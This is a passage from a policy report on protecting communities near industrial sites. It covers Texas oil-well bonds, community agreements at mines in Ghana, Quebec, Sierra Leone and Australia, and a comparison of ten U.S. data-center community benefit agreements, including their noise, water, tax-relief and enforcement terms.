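A blowout is an uncontrolled release of oil, gas or other fluid from a well. Boomhower found that Texas blowouts fell by 51% relative to Louisiana's trend, so part of the 69% drop may reflect changes across the industry. The fall in orphan wells hardly changed when he made a similar comparison. He also checked the other rules Texas introduced in 2001 and 2002, most of which dealt with paperwork or tax credits.

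The evidence is weaker for blowouts than for orphan wells. Boomhower couldn't reliably match blowouts to companies, so he could not confirm that small firms caused the improvement. He also measured blowouts and violations from the month the law passed, nine months before anyone needed a bond. Companies may have prepared early, but another change in those months could have contributed to the improvement.

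Even so, these results come closer to measuring local harm than any of the income studies from Brazil or Peru. An orphan well can leak into someone's drinking water, and a blowout endangers anyone nearby. The bonds prevented some of this harm by making companies more careful and driving out the worst ones. Large drillers already had enough money to lose, and the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) notes that their violations did not change meaningfully.

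### Bonds that are too small

*Texas has thousands of abandoned oil and gas wells* (The Texas Tribune, 2025) reports that Texas still had nearly 8,900 orphan wells in May 2025, among more than 150,000 inactive wells, and that at least eight wells had burst since late 2024. One leaked for more than two months, and another opened a sinkhole 200 feet wide. The head of the state regulator said that new orphan wells were appearing faster than the state could plug old ones.

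The bonds are far smaller than the cost of cleanup. An operator with 100 or more wells must post a $250,000 bond, according to the Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies’ Parting Gift*. That is $2,500 a well for a company with 100 wells and $250 a well for a company with 1,000. Plugging and cleaning up a typical abandoned well costs $20,000 to $40,000. The Pulitzer Center (2021) reported that bonds covered only a sixth of Texas's cleanup costs in 2015 and would cover 18% of the cost of plugging New Mexico's orphan wells.

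Such small bonds could still have a large effect in 2002 because many of the companies were tiny. A fifth of them earned less than about $27,000 a year from oil and gas. A bond that a big producer could easily afford could be too expensive for a company that small, and insurers had a reason to look closely at the small company's record. But a bond high enough to drive out the weakest companies may be too low to pay for cleaning up the wells of a larger company that fails later.

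Owners can also avoid cleanup costs by selling their wells. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, tracks hundreds of thousands of wells in four states from 1992 to 2023. About 8% of wells change operators in a typical year, and the least valuable ones tend to go to companies that earn less. These transfers can make economic sense, since a small firm with low costs may keep an old well running, but they can also let a rich company pass the cleanup to a buyer that will never pay for it. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) reports that inactive wells that had changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely to be plugged five years later than those that had not. Wells that went to small firms were the least likely to be plugged.

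Bankruptcy law offers less protection than it appears to. Cleanup duties survive bankruptcy and rank ahead of many other debts, according to the energy-finance institute IEEFA. But one researcher told DeSmog, for *With Bankruptcies Mounting*, that regulators may be "first in line when there is nothing there." Another said a state has the most bargaining power before it issues the permit. At that point, a company that wants to drill has to find the money or an insurer willing to back it.

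In 2025 Texas passed a law requiring owners to plug wells that have been idle for 15 years, and the regulator must start enforcing it by September 2027. The deadline may help while an owner is still solvent, but it does little if the owner runs out of money before the 15 years are up.

### A cleanup bond for a data center

Closing a data center could mean removing generators, fuel tanks, batteries, cooling equipment and perhaps the building itself, though another company may want the building, and there is no pit or leaking well to clean up. The largest campuses are so new that hardly anyone has had to pay to close one, so a county can't look up a typical price as Texas can for wells. It would need an independent engineer's estimate and a rule that the estimate be updated every few years, because costs can rise quickly. The Texas Observer reported that the cost of plugging wells had risen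 by 30% to 300% in parts of the state within a decade.

A data center's legal owner may be financially much weaker than the company named in the press release. Developers often create a separate company for a single site and rent the building to a cloud or AI company. If the tenant leaves when its chips are out of date, the site company may have a half-empty building, a large loan and no other income. The tenant may be very rich, but it owes the county nothing unless it has signed an agreement with the county. A county can ask for a guarantee from the parent company or the tenant, but that guarantee depends on the company's ability to pay. A bond from an independent insurer protects the county even if the site company, its parent and the tenant all fail.

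The Texas results suggest that a bond would change the conduct of a thinly financed developer more than that of a large cloud company. A large company that runs its own site already has money that a court can reach, and putting a few million dollars at risk would hardly affect how it runs its generators. Fines and enforceable noise limits matter more for such a company, and the bond would mainly protect the county if the site were later sold to a financially weaker owner. The county should therefore require any buyer to post a new bond before it releases the seller's.

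The developer of a large project should be able to afford a cleanup bond. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt AI data center is worth roughly $10 billion over its life. A $20 million bond would be 0.2% of that, and the developer would pay an insurer only a fraction of the $20 million each year. If a developer can't find an insurer, perhaps the county should turn it away. Some data-center agreements already contain decommissioning clauses or letters of credit, which are banks' promises to pay, and utilities may separately demand collateral for new power lines and power plants.

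A county could also write the bond to cover damage during operation. If the operator exceeded its noise limit and failed to fix the problem within 60 days, the county could draw on the bond to pay for sound barriers, and the operator would have to replenish the bond. Neighbors would then have some protection while the data center was running, when most of the harm to them is likely to occur.

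## Case studies of community agreements at mines

Besides relying on state rules such as cleanup bonds, a mine's neighbors can negotiate their own protections in a community development agreement with the company. These agreements are now standard practice in Canada, where the law firm Cassels cites a count of more than 500 at mines since 2000. Companies and communities keep most of them confidential, so researchers can rarely compare what a company promised with what it did. There is even less evidence about how the agreements affect residents' lives.

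### What the agreements contain

A company usually signs an agreement with one or more Indigenous or local communities, acting through chiefs, elected councils or a regional organization. It may pay them a fixed yearly sum, a royalty or a share of profit, often through a trust or foundation. It may also set targets for local hiring, pay for training and favor local suppliers. Environmental clauses range from a promise to obey the law to joint monitoring of the site. Some agreements also create a committee to oversee the work, a procedure for settling disputes and a date for reviewing the terms. In return, the community commonly has to support the project, as Gibson and O’Faircheallaigh (2026) explain in *IBA Community Toolkit*, a guide for Indigenous negotiators.

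Few countries require mining companies to sign agreements with communities. Boakye, Cascadden and colleagues (2018), in *Implementing the Ahafo Benefit Agreements*, count 32 countries whose mining laws require specific benefits for communities. Only a handful of those, including Mongolia, Nigeria, Papua New Guinea, Sierra Leone and South Africa, require a formal agreement. In most of Canada the requirement is unwritten, but companies treat it as real. IIED's *Mapping community development requirements in the mining sector*, a catalogue of laws from 54 countries, warns that legal requirements often fail to produce meaningful development.

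### A model agreement in Ghana

The World Bank regards the agreements at Ahafo, a gold mine in central Ghana, as an example of best practice. Newmont, an American company, started commercial production there in 2006 and signed three agreements with ten communities in 2008, drawing on its experience at Yanacocha in Peru. Boakye and colleagues interviewed 109 people about the results in 2017, after some residents asked for advice.

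The two sides negotiated through a forum of more than 50 chiefs, officials, company staff and representatives of groups such as women and young people. Newmont paid for the communities' lawyer, whom the communities chose. By Newmont's own account, the lawyers arrived after the parties had settled the terms, to put them in writing. The communities' lawyer explained the draft in the local language but did not argue for changes, and the communities had no other expert. None of the residents interviewed, including chiefs who had copies, said they had read the agreements.

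Newmont pays a development foundation $1 for every ounce of gold it sells and 1% of the mine's pre-tax profit. By the end of 2016 it had paid about $23 million, or roughly 0.4% of the gold's value at average market prices. The foundation had financed 75 infrastructure projects and more than 6,000 scholarships, and residents generally thought it well run. But Boakye and colleagues estimated from public accounts that the formula should have yielded $8.7 million more over nine years. Newmont is allowed to first deduct the mine's transactions with its other companies, which could explain the gap, but outsiders can't check. This weakness led Polimetrics to prefer a share of revenue for data centers.

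Jobs mattered more to residents, many of whom believed they had given up farmland in exchange for work. Newmont promised that local people would hold at least 35% of jobs at the mine, rising to 50% within ten years. Newmont missed the 35% target, and in 2014 the forum agreed to lower it to 24%, which shocked many residents. By March 2017 the local share had reached 42%, counting temporary and part-time workers.

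The agreements did least to address harm from the mine. One called for residents to help monitor the mine's environmental and social effects, but nine years later this program had not started, despite a cyanide spill in 2009. Newmont said in 2018 that community representatives were taking part in a separate water-monitoring program and that the full program would begin in 2019. Some residents feared that anyone who reported a problem would lose the chance of a job at the mine.

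The agreements left compensation for lost land almost entirely to Ghanaian law. The first phase of the mine displaced about 9,600 people, and for much of the land Newmont paid only for crops and buildings, not for fallow fields. The International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's private-sector arm, lent Newmont $125 million in 2006, and its involvement led the company to improve its compensation.

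Boakye and colleagues could not say whether the agreements had left people better off, because nobody had collected baseline data or followed a similar group of communities without agreements. They cite a survey of two affected communities in which residents' satisfaction with their incomes and public services had, if anything, fallen since the mine opened. The survey can't separate the effect of the agreements from that of the mine, but it gives little support to Ahafo's reputation as a model.

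### Profit sharing in northern Quebec

The Raglan nickel mine has paid its neighbors much more. In 1995 its owner, Falconbridge, signed an agreement with two Inuit villages, Salluit and Kangiqsujuaq, and with Makivik, which oversees development in their region, Nunavik. Nunatsiaq News' *Raglan Mine figures continue to disappoint* put the expected payments at C$75 million or more over the mine's planned 20 years. Profit sharing alone has since paid C$250 million, according to CIM Magazine, and the mine is still running.

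A profit share rises and falls with the mine's profit. Raglan's payment to Makivik rose from C$9.3 million in 2006 to C$16.7 million in 2007, according to Natural Resources Canada's *Raglan Mine*. A profit share can also yield nothing for years. At Mary River, an iron mine in Nunavut, an Inuit organization is entitled to a royalty of up to 13% of net profit under an old mineral claim. Oceans North's *Assessment of the Mary River Project Impacts and Benefits* (2025) reports that no royalty had yet accrued. Neighbors who live with dust every year would be better protected by a minimum payment that doesn't depend on profit.

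Jobs were harder to deliver than money at Raglan. The agreement's target was a workforce that was 20% Inuit, but ten years after the signing only 82 of 527 employees, or about 16%, were Inuit. Inuit-owned businesses did better and now provide about a quarter of the mine's contracted services, according to Makivvik (formerly spelled Makivik).

The agreement also provides for environmental monitoring with Inuit participation, and a committee of three Inuit and three company members discusses environmental concerns. Residents therefore have a regular way to raise a problem, but payment and job totals can't show whether the company fixed it. Rodon, Lévesque and Blais (2013), in *De Rankin Inlet à Raglan, le développement minier et les communautés inuit*, surveyed the two villages about the mine's social effects in 2012, 17 years after the signing. A survey that late can record what residents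 think of the mine, but without earlier information for comparison it can't establish how their lives have changed.

### Two mining disputes in Sierra Leone

Communities in Sierra Leone have bargained with far less money and legal support. The country had only about 100 lawyers in 2003, nearly all in the capital, so several organizations trained community paralegals, who know basic law and help people negotiate or complain to the authorities. *Squeezing Justice Out of a Broken System* (Maru and Gauri 2018) describes two mining cases that these paralegals handled.

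The Cluff Gold Company had used land in Valunia chiefdom for 15 years without paying rent, saying it was only exploring. A paralegal established that the law entitled landowners to rent, and traveled with residents to the mining ministry in the capital. An official there warned the company that it could lose its licence if it didn't reach an agreement. After eight months of talks, Cluff agreed to pay up to about $47,000 a year, rising 3% annually, plus eight years of back rent. It also promised wells, latrines, road repairs and preference for local youths in hiring. But the contract contained no environmental protections, and the promises aren't evidence of what Cluff later built.

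In the second case, the Sierra Leone Diamond Corporation had dammed a river and flooded farms, broken the only bridge linking six villages to the main road, and left open pits as deep as a two-story building. It had also delivered almost none of the jobs, payments and public works it had promised. Residents and paralegals documented the damage and wrote to the company, which soon stopped answering. It responded after a British lawyer wrote to its London office and threatened an international complaint, and it then cleared the river, repaired the bridge and paid residents to fill the pits.

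Compensation for lost crops and trees was still under discussion when the local paralegal left for a training course. A company representative then visited the village and offered the chiefs mobile phones and about $2,000 in cash to settle every claim. It was the hungry season before the harvest, and the chiefs accepted. The farmers received a small fraction of what they thought they were owed, and the company never paid any more.

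The agreement failed, but the earlier pressure had removed some of the harm, which did more for neighbors than much of the spending at Ahafo. The evidence is only a case history, however, and Maru helped found the paralegal group involved. He and Gauri also compared disputes in areas with and without paralegals. Where paralegals worked, 66% of the people involved thought the outcome was fair, compared with 60% elsewhere. Only one of those disputes concerned mining, so the comparison can't show how well paralegals do against a company.

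Paralegals now help residents choose a negotiating committee that includes chiefs, women, young people and people from outside the area's founding families. All messages from the company go to the whole committee, which may not settle without consulting everyone affected. Under that rule, the farmers would not have recognized an agreement signed only by the chiefs, although a court might still have enforced it.

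### What separates strong agreements from weak ones

A few cases can't show which features matter in general. O’Faircheallaigh (2004), in *Native Title and Agreement Making in the Mining Industry*, gathered information on agreements for 73 Australian mining and pipeline projects and developed scales to compare them. His scale for environmental clauses measures how much influence the Indigenous party gains:

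| Score | What the agreement provides |
|---|---|
| Negative | Limits on rights that the community already has |
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | A promise by the company to obey environmental law |
| 2 | Consultation with the community |
| 3 | Access to information and independent experts |
| 4 | A right to suggest improvements, which the company must address |
| 5 | Joint decisions on some or all environmental matters |
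| 6 | Power for the community to act alone within set limits |

A data-center agreement that only repeated the county's noise limit would score 1, and many Australian agreements did little better. *Indigenous Participation in Environmental Management of Mining Projects* (2005) found that most of the agreements it examined did not increase Aboriginal participation in environmental management, and attributed this to weak negotiating positions.

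Payments varied just as widely. Some agreements provided no money, while others gave the community more than 3% of the value of production. O'Faircheallaigh found that communities that received little money also tended to get weak environmental protection, and that agreements that were strong in one area tended to be strong in the others. The differences therefore came mainly from how much power a community had, not from what it chose to ask for. The size of the mine did not explain them either, since some small mines had among the best terms.

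The law accounted for part of the difference. Australia's Native Title Act gave an Indigenous group an initial six months to negotiate, after which either side could go to arbitration. The arbitrator could not award a royalty and, when O'Faircheallaigh wrote, had never refused a mine. A company could therefore wait for arbitration, where the community risked losing any royalty. Communities generally got worse terms under this system than under laws that gave them more power.

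But agreements under the same law differed greatly, and some companies gave good terms where no law made them negotiate. O'Faircheallaigh (2021), in *Explaining outcomes from negotiated agreements in Australia and Canada*, argues that political mobilization explains the outcomes better than the legal system does. A community has bargaining power if it can delay a project in court or embarrass the government that supports it. It also has to stay united. Gibson and O'Faircheallaigh describe an Australian community in which some people cared most about culture and the environment and others about jobs. The two groups agreed to reject any deal that was weak on either, and they won good terms on both.

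Even a strong agreement needs people and money to carry it out. O’Faircheallaigh reports a review of 40 Australian and Canadian agreements, of which only seven set aside any resources for this work. Half had no clause for a formal review, and only one contained penalties for breaking specific promises.

### The power to refuse

A community bargains from the strongest position when it has the right to refuse a project. The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples calls on governments to consult Indigenous peoples in order to obtain their free, prior and informed consent before approving projects on their land. "Free" means that the consent was given without pressure.

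Many national laws give Indigenous peoples a right to be consulted but no right to refuse. In Peru, a 2011 law requires the state to consult them about measures that affect their rights, but the state makes the final decision if they can't agree. Consultation may improve a project's terms, but it offers little to people who don't want the project. This limit also matters for conflict, because some protesters want better terms and others want no mine. Boakye and colleagues contrast Ahafo, where protesters who benefited from the mine mostly wanted a fairer share and better treatment, with many Latin American cases in which protests grew into strong movements against mining.

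Some communities have been able to refuse a project in practice. The Mirrar, the traditional owners of land at Jabiluka in northern Australia, opposed a uranium mine there through the media, lobbying and pressure on the company's shareholders. Rio Tinto eventually agreed to refill the mine entrance it had built and not to resume work without the Mirrar's consent. The campaign prevented the harm, which no benefits clause could have done. Some American tribes have used their own legal powers to pause data centers.

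Consent also requires time and independent advice. *Negotiating large-scale land deals in Sierra Leone* (Conteh, 2017) describes a village that had two days to consider a 50-year farmland lease at $5 an acre a year. The lease covered all the village's fields, and women who farmed some of them didn't know about the plan. Landowners called in Conteh's organization, Namati, which found that the draft would let the company divert streams and demolish buildings without compensation. Namati's paralegals worked with more than 85 communities on land contracts in 2016, and Conteh reports that newer drafts protect shared water and make spoken promises enforceable.

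This advice needs a reliable source of funding. Maru and Gauri cite an estimate that paralegals could serve all of Sierra Leone for $2 million a year, but most of the paralegals' funding comes from foreign donors, who can withdraw it. A company can pay, as Newmont did, but residents may then doubt that the adviser is on their side. Sierra Leone's land policy proposes a common fund that investors would pay into, so that no community depends on the company it is negotiating with. A state could use the same arrangement to provide small counties with a lawyer and an engineer before they negotiate with a data-center developer.

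### Leaders, secrets and the right to object

Critics of these agreements point out that companies often deal with a few leaders who then keep the benefits. At Ahafo, residents complained that chiefs dominated the forum while competing for contracts at the mine. Some accused leaders of taking bribes to certify outsiders as local workers. Complaints about the main agreement had to go through a chief, so residents had no obvious way to complain about the chief. The Mozambican experiment found a similar danger when only leaders received information. Newmont responded to the bribery complaints by having leaders certify workers together, in front of company staff. An independent office that took complaints from individuals would have been a stronger remedy.

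Confidentiality makes this kind of abuse harder to detect. Levitan and Cameron note that the parties sometimes withhold the terms even from members of the communities that signed. Companies usually insist on secrecy, but some Indigenous groups also defend it, and they have reason to, since Australian governments have cut funding to communities that received mining money. Gibson and O’Faircheallaigh still argue that secrecy mainly helps companies and governments, because remote communities that don't know what others obtained keep accepting poor terms. A community could publish the environmental and hiring clauses and keep its payments private.

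An agreement can also take away a community's means of preventing harm. Some contracts bar the community from objecting to permits, appealing to regulators or criticizing the project. Gibson and O'Faircheallaigh report that one company used such a clause to argue that an Indigenous group could not oppose a water licence for an expansion. Defenders of these clauses usually say the community trades political pressure for enforceable promises, which may be fair if the promises are specific and a court will uphold them. At Ahafo, the agreements on jobs and community relations expressly created no enforceable rights, and only the foundation's funding was binding. A safer contract would let the community object to any later permit or expansion, since nobody can judge the harm from a project that the company hasn't yet designed.

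### Would these communities have done well anyway?

Boakye and colleagues cite a study of three diamond mines in northern Canada which found that agreements were generally delivering benefits. The communities that gained most already had negotiating experience, some authority over their land and more political influence. They might have secured jobs and cleaner water through regulators or courts even without an agreement. Comparing them with communities that won weak agreements would therefore exaggerate the agreements' effect.

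Research on land rights deals with this problem somewhat better. *The effect of First Nations modern treaties on local income* compared Canadian Indigenous communities that had implemented a modern treaty, which clarifies who owns land and resources, with similar communities that had not. Treaties raised real incomes by about 17%, mostly through employment, and workers outside mining gained too. However, these treaties gave communities control over land, which an agreement with a mine may not do.

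## What ten data-center agreements say

Cities and counties have begun to sign contracts with data-center developers that resemble the agreements between mines and their neighbors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground*, published in September 2026, compares what companies promised in ten of these contracts. None of the ten has outcome data yet, and the comparison includes no measurements of noise, water use or air quality that could show whether the promises protected anyone. In Cedar Rapids, Iowa, for example, the developer expected to finish its first phase only in late 2026.

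Until such data exist, mining agreements can serve as a guide. A data-center contract can avoid the weaknesses of the agreements at Ahafo in Ghana by requiring noise tests before construction, fixing payments in dollars and setting a penalty for each broken promise.

### How often each promise appears

The Federation of American Scientists introduces the ten documents as executed agreements, but not all of them are. Pima County, Arizona, has only a memorandum, and Frederick County, Maryland, had put its agreement out for public comment. Some terms in St. Louis may still be under negotiation. The Warrenton, Missouri, document is a cost-benefit analysis of the agreement. The researchers found their first examples through blog posts and news articles, as they explain in the federation's *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements*, and they needed public records requests to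 get some of the others. The ten may therefore not be typical.

| Subject | Agreements that mention it | What the terms amount to |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes | 9 | Six grant local tax relief |
| Financial contributions | 8 | Seven set or estimate payments; one leaves them to the company |
| Jobs | 7 | Three attach a financial penalty to a shortfall |
| Water | 6 | Two set daily limits, two restrict the cooling system, two defer to other documents |
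| Noise | 5 | Two set decibel limits, one uses the noise level before construction, one requires sound barriers and yearly reports, one sets no limit |
| Electronic waste | 2 | One requires a disposal plan, one a certified recycler |

A document can mention a topic without promising much about it. The El Paso, Texas, agreement counts as mentioning water because it refers to a separate contract with the water utility. All ten documents mention compliance with the law, but a promise to obey environmental law earns only one point out of six on O'Faircheallaigh's scale for mining agreements.

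The Federation of American Scientists understates the job terms that hosts won. It reports no binding employment terms in its summary, but its own entries describe three sets of penalties. El Paso cuts the developer's tax rebate if employment falls below 50. In Warrenton, the developer owes extra payments in lieu of taxes if it fails to create 70 jobs with an average wage of at least $100,000. In St. Louis, the developer owes liquidated damages, which are sums fixed in advance, if it hires too few people. O'Faircheallaigh's review of 40 mining agreements found only one with penalties for breaking specific promises, so these hosts did comparatively well, although job penalties don't help residents who lose sleep because of fan noise.

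### Lancaster's limits on water and noise

The agreement in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, has the most detailed environmental terms of the ten. Chirisa Technology Parks plans three buildings on two campuses there, with about two million square feet of floor space. The city council was due to vote on the agreement on November 20, 2025, according to WHP 580's *Lancaster Council Votes on Data Center Agreement* (2025). The city has published an unsigned draft, *Community Benefits Agreement* (2025).

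Each campus may use no more than 20,000 gallons of municipal water a day. That is about as much as 65 American households use, according to *Community Benefits Agreements and Data Center Development*, a review from Columbia Law School's Sabin Center for Climate Change Law. The previous user consumed 100,000 to 125,000 gallons a day, according to the City of Lancaster's *About the Community Benefits Agreement*. The developer must also use closed-loop cooling, which recirculates the same water. The limit is easy to check because the water supplier can read the meter, but it doesn't cover water from other sources, such as wells.

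Under the noise clause, engineers measure the quietest hour at nearby homes before construction, separately for day and night, and the campus may not send more noise than that to those homes. On a quiet street, the resulting limit could be stricter than any fixed limit in the other agreements, although the Sabin Center review criticizes the clause for not specifying a decibel limit. The testing rules are a bigger weakness. The owners must test when they complete the buildings, but after that the city can request a new test only in response to a reasonable complaint, and at most once every two years. If a fan became loud a month after a test, it could stay loud for a long time before anyone had proof.

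The clean-energy clause requires all electricity to be "derived from clean energy sources", but the owners can comply by buying certificates for clean power generated anywhere in the United States. They can also satisfy the clause for the full 20-year term by showing a ten-year contract before opening. Air quality near the site depends more on the backup generators than on this clause. The owners must fit the generators with selective catalytic reduction, which removes nitrogen oxides from exhaust, but the agreement does not specify how much pollution the equipment must remove.

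Columbia Law School also objects to vague wording elsewhere in the contract. The owners must "reasonably maximize" rainwater capture and make "good faith efforts" to hire local people, and a court would struggle to decide whether they had broken either promise. The contract does not state how many megawatts the buildings will use, so residents can't easily judge whether the benefits are in proportion to the project's size.

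### Lancaster's money and its late start

The owners promise $20 million, half to a community foundation for economic development and half to a city fund for sustainability and clean energy. Because these sums are fixed, the company can't reduce them through accounting, as a mining company might reduce its reported profit. A $20 million letter of credit, or a corporate guarantee if the city accepts one, backs the payments. Some accounts add $250,000 for planning, but the City of Lancaster draft counts that as an advance on the $20 million.

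Lancaster gets $10 million for each of the two buildings on the eastern campus, half when construction financing arrives and half when the building starts operating. If Chirisa never built the second one, Lancaster would get only $10 million. The third building, on the western campus, would contain about half of the project's floor space but add nothing to these payments.

Residents have little control over the money. A six-member committee decides how to spend the foundation's share, and two of its members represent the owners. The others come from city government, an economic development company and the foundation, and the mayor appoints one member. According to Columbia Law School, a local group called Lancaster Stands Up reported that it received a version of the agreement only two days before the council vote. The terms are at least public, unlike those of most Canadian mining agreements.

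The city had also started bargaining late. In February 2025 its zoning officer told the developer that existing rules allowed data centers on both sites, and demolition permits followed in June. The Federation of American Scientists' *Empowering Communities through Community Benefit Agreements in AI-Fueled Data Center Development* attributes the lack of hiring targets, air monitoring and an independent community board to this timing. That is plausible, because a developer with permission to build loses little by refusing a request. But the same memo also praises Lancaster for acting before key approvals were final.

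For its part, Lancaster agreed to exempt the project from the new zoning rules it was preparing for data centers, provided that the developer submits plans for the western campus within two years. Mining companies seek similar protection from new rules through stabilization clauses. If Lancaster's new rules are stricter than the contract, people living near these two campuses will have less protection than people near any later data center.

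### Frederick County, Festus and DeKalb

Three other agreements in the comparison by the Federation of American Scientists differ sharply from Lancaster's:

| | Lancaster, Pennsylvania | Frederick County, Maryland | Festus, Missouri | DeKalb, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | $20 million | Over $110 million | $45 million, if the developer gets its tax relief | None listed |
| Local tax relief | None | None | 75% to 100% of equipment tax for 25 years | Half the city's electricity tax for 20 years |
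| Noise limit | Level before construction, at nearby homes | 55 decibels at the site boundary | 60 decibels at residential property lines | No decibel limit |
| Water | 20,000 gallons a day per campus | 300,000 gallons of drinking water a day, once recycled water is available | Left to a later plan | No limit listed |

Frederick County's noise limit is the clearest example of a contract that gives neighbors more protection than the law does. It is 15 decibels below the 70 that the industrial zoning there would allow, a drop people hear as roughly a two-thirds cut in loudness. The limit also applies at the edge of the site, before the sound has faded on its way to nearby houses, so it is stricter than Festus's limit by more than the five-decibel difference between them.

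The package is also unusually large, at $110 million. Frederick Pulse's *County Executive Announces $110 Million Community Benefit Agreement* (2026) names Catellus as the developer and the Frederick Digital Campus as the project. According to Tom's Hardware's *Maryland data center developers offer residents biggest-ever US community benefits package*, the package includes $30 million for an elementary school, as well as parks, a fire engine and a training center. These projects could help the whole county without compensating people who live beside the site. The county can move money between projects without the developer's consent, so it could spend some of it on the closest neighbors.

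In return, the county froze its zoning rules during construction. If it later restricts the project, it breaches the agreement, and the developer's deadlines pause until the restriction ends. Catellus also promised to support a state tax on data-center equipment, although the legislature may never pass one.

The noise and lighting limits in the Festus agreement repeat the city code, so they add nothing new. But the agreement contains one of the few clauses among the ten aimed at the people closest to the site. Owners of certain homes within 1,000 feet can choose to sell them under a buyout program, which stays open until three years after the city allows the developer to occupy the building. This means a family could live next to the finished data center for a while before deciding. How well the program protects homeowners will depend on the buyout price.

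DeKalb's residents seem to have gained the least. The site must be at least 100 feet from homes, but the agreement sets no decibel limit, makes clean energy optional and allows the developer to run the site on generators until the grid connection is ready. Local rules passed after the project's approval don't apply unless the developer chooses to follow them, so the city may find it hard to tighten the rules if the generators prove too loud.

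### When a payment is smaller than the tax given up

Six of the ten hosts granted tax relief, and several of them also received a community payment. The payment is easier to see than the relief, because officials can announce it and spend it on a park, while the relief is tax revenue the host never collects. In an example from the Federation of American Scientists, a developer that saves $90 a year for ten years through an abatement must pay $900 into a community fund to replace the revenue the host gave up.

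Cedar Rapids fell far short of that. QTS, a data-center company, will pay $300,000 a year for each phase of its project into a "community betterment fund", up to $18 million. In return, it gets back 70% of its property tax on each phase for 20 years, subject to limits. The city estimated that the original plan would generate $1 billion in property tax, of which it would rebate $529 million (Hogan, 2024, *Planning for second Cedar Rapids data center campus progresses*). The full $18 million is about 3.4% of that rebate.

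In December 2025 the council approved expanding the project to up to seven phases, according to Corridor Business Journal's *Scope of QTS data project in Cedar Rapids continuing to grow*. The city now expected $2 billion in property tax and a rebate of up to $1 billion, but the fund's limit stayed at $18 million. The fund could therefore fall to 1.8% of the rebate. Each phase contributes $6 million over 20 years, so three phases reach the limit and the other four add nothing to the fund. The rebate is a percentage and has no such limit.

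The rebate looks like an expensive way to create jobs. *Cedar Rapids City Council OKs amended QTS development agreement* (Nieland, 2025) puts the minimum at 15 permanent jobs per phase, or 105 in all. If QTS hired only the minimum, the rebate could reach $9.5 million per job. The Federation of American Scientists puts the average subsidy at $1.4 million to $2.1 million per permanent data-center job.

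Council members, however, supported the deal unanimously, and one argued that large projects help pay for local services at a time when the state legislature might limit property taxes, according to Corridor Business Journal's *Cedar Rapids council approves development agreement for QTS data center project*. Members suggested using the fund for police, fire services and nonprofits, The Gazette reported, although the city planned to write its rules only after the first payment.

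The best argument for the rebate is that QTS might have built elsewhere without it. Under the original estimates, local governments would keep $471 million of the property tax and receive $18 million for the fund, a total of $489 million. Without the rebate, they would have collected $1 billion if QTS came and nothing if it didn't. On revenue alone, the rebate was the better choice if the chance of QTS coming anyway was below 49%.

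Slattery estimated that about half of subsidized firms would have gone elsewhere without their subsidies, which would put Cedar Rapids almost exactly at break-even. Jensen estimated that in Texas at least 85% of projects would have come anyway. At that rate, refusing would have brought in $850 million on average, far more than $489 million. But QTS probably had more places to choose from than most of the companies in Texas.

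The calculation also leaves out the cost of hosting the project. Suppose noise, road repairs and extra services cost local people $100 million. The project is then worth $389 million with the rebate and $900 million if it comes without one. The break-even chance falls to 43%, because a host should pay less to attract a project that does more harm.

Some developers have gone ahead without local tax relief. Lancaster gave Chirisa no city tax break, and in St. Louis the developer agreed not to seek any abatement or subsidy. The St. Louis developer will also make a community payment of $30 per square foot, or almost $16 million. Projected tax revenue there is much larger, at $432 million over ten years. Quincy, Washington, used tax revenue from data centers to replace a hospital, upgrade its high school and help lower residents' property taxes, according to *No Free Ride* (Schmidt, 2026), a memo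 from the think tank Third Way.

Developers can also recover part of a community payment through a general tax cut. If a town uses the payment to lower everyone's property tax rate, the data center could receive most of the benefit as the largest taxpayer. Middlesex Township, Pennsylvania, tried to prevent this in its $14 million *Community Benefits Agreement* (2026), which is not among the ten. The developer must repay what it saves if the township uses the money to cut its rate, but the repayment depends on the property's assessed value at the time of the agreement. If the site was worth $10 million then and $1 billion once built, the township would recover only 1% of the saving.

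### What happens when a company breaks a promise

Nine of the ten documents describe remedies, and most give the company time to fix a problem first. This "cure period" is 15 days in DeKalb, 30 in Festus, 60 in Cedar Rapids and Frederick County, and 90 in Marysville, Ohio. Lancaster allows ten business days for a missed payment and 30 to 60 days for anything else. A cure period is reasonable when a faulty chiller needs a new part, but it works badly for intermittent noise, because a company could fix the problem in time and break the limit again the next month. Lancaster's draft has no separate penalty for repeated breaches.

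Lancaster's money is much better protected than its noise limit. The city can draw on the letter of credit if an owner misses a payment. To enforce the noise limit, it has to wait out the cure period and then go to court, where it can ask for an order to comply or even to stop operations. A judge may hesitate to shut down a data center over a few decibels, and a small city may not want to pay for the lawsuit. Residents can't sue under the contract because only the city and the owners can enforce it.

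Several agreements limit what a host can recover. Festus, DeKalb and Pima County gave up consequential damages, which cover the indirect losses that follow from a broken promise. If noise lowered house prices and reduced the city's property tax revenue, the city probably could not claim the difference. DeKalb kept an exception for serious misconduct and can still ask a court to order the developer to keep its promises. Pima County gave up the right to seek such an order, so the developer's promise of air cooling, which would save a great deal of water in a desert county, may be hard to enforce.

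The legal owner may also have little money. In Lancaster, each owner is a separate company whose liability is limited to its interest in the property. In Cedar Rapids, each building has a different owner. A site company whose property is heavily mortgaged could have almost nothing left to lose. Texas tried to solve the same problem with bonds for oil wells.

Nine of the ten agreements cover changes in the project's ownership. Lancaster requires a buyer to take on the seller's obligations before the sale. Frederick County is stricter. It must approve the buyer, and lenders must accept that the county's agreement ranks ahead of their claims, so the promises should remain in force if a lender seizes the site. In El Paso, however, the developer can transfer the agreement to an affiliate or a future owner just by giving notice, and lenders have no duties under it. Marysville releases the original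 company from liability once the company has notified the city of certain transfers.

Nobody knows how well the closing terms will work. Several people interviewed by the Federation of American Scientists had never heard of a data center shutting down. Lancaster's draft requires the owners to remove computing equipment, and St. Louis requires a closure plan once a site has been empty for a year, but the comparison describes no cleanup bond. Lancaster's letters of credit cover payments to the two funds and the clean-energy promise, so they would not pay to remove abandoned generators. Marysville has the strongest exit clause. If operations stop for more than a year, it can recover up to the full amount of tax exempted for that year and the previous two, secured by a claim on the property.

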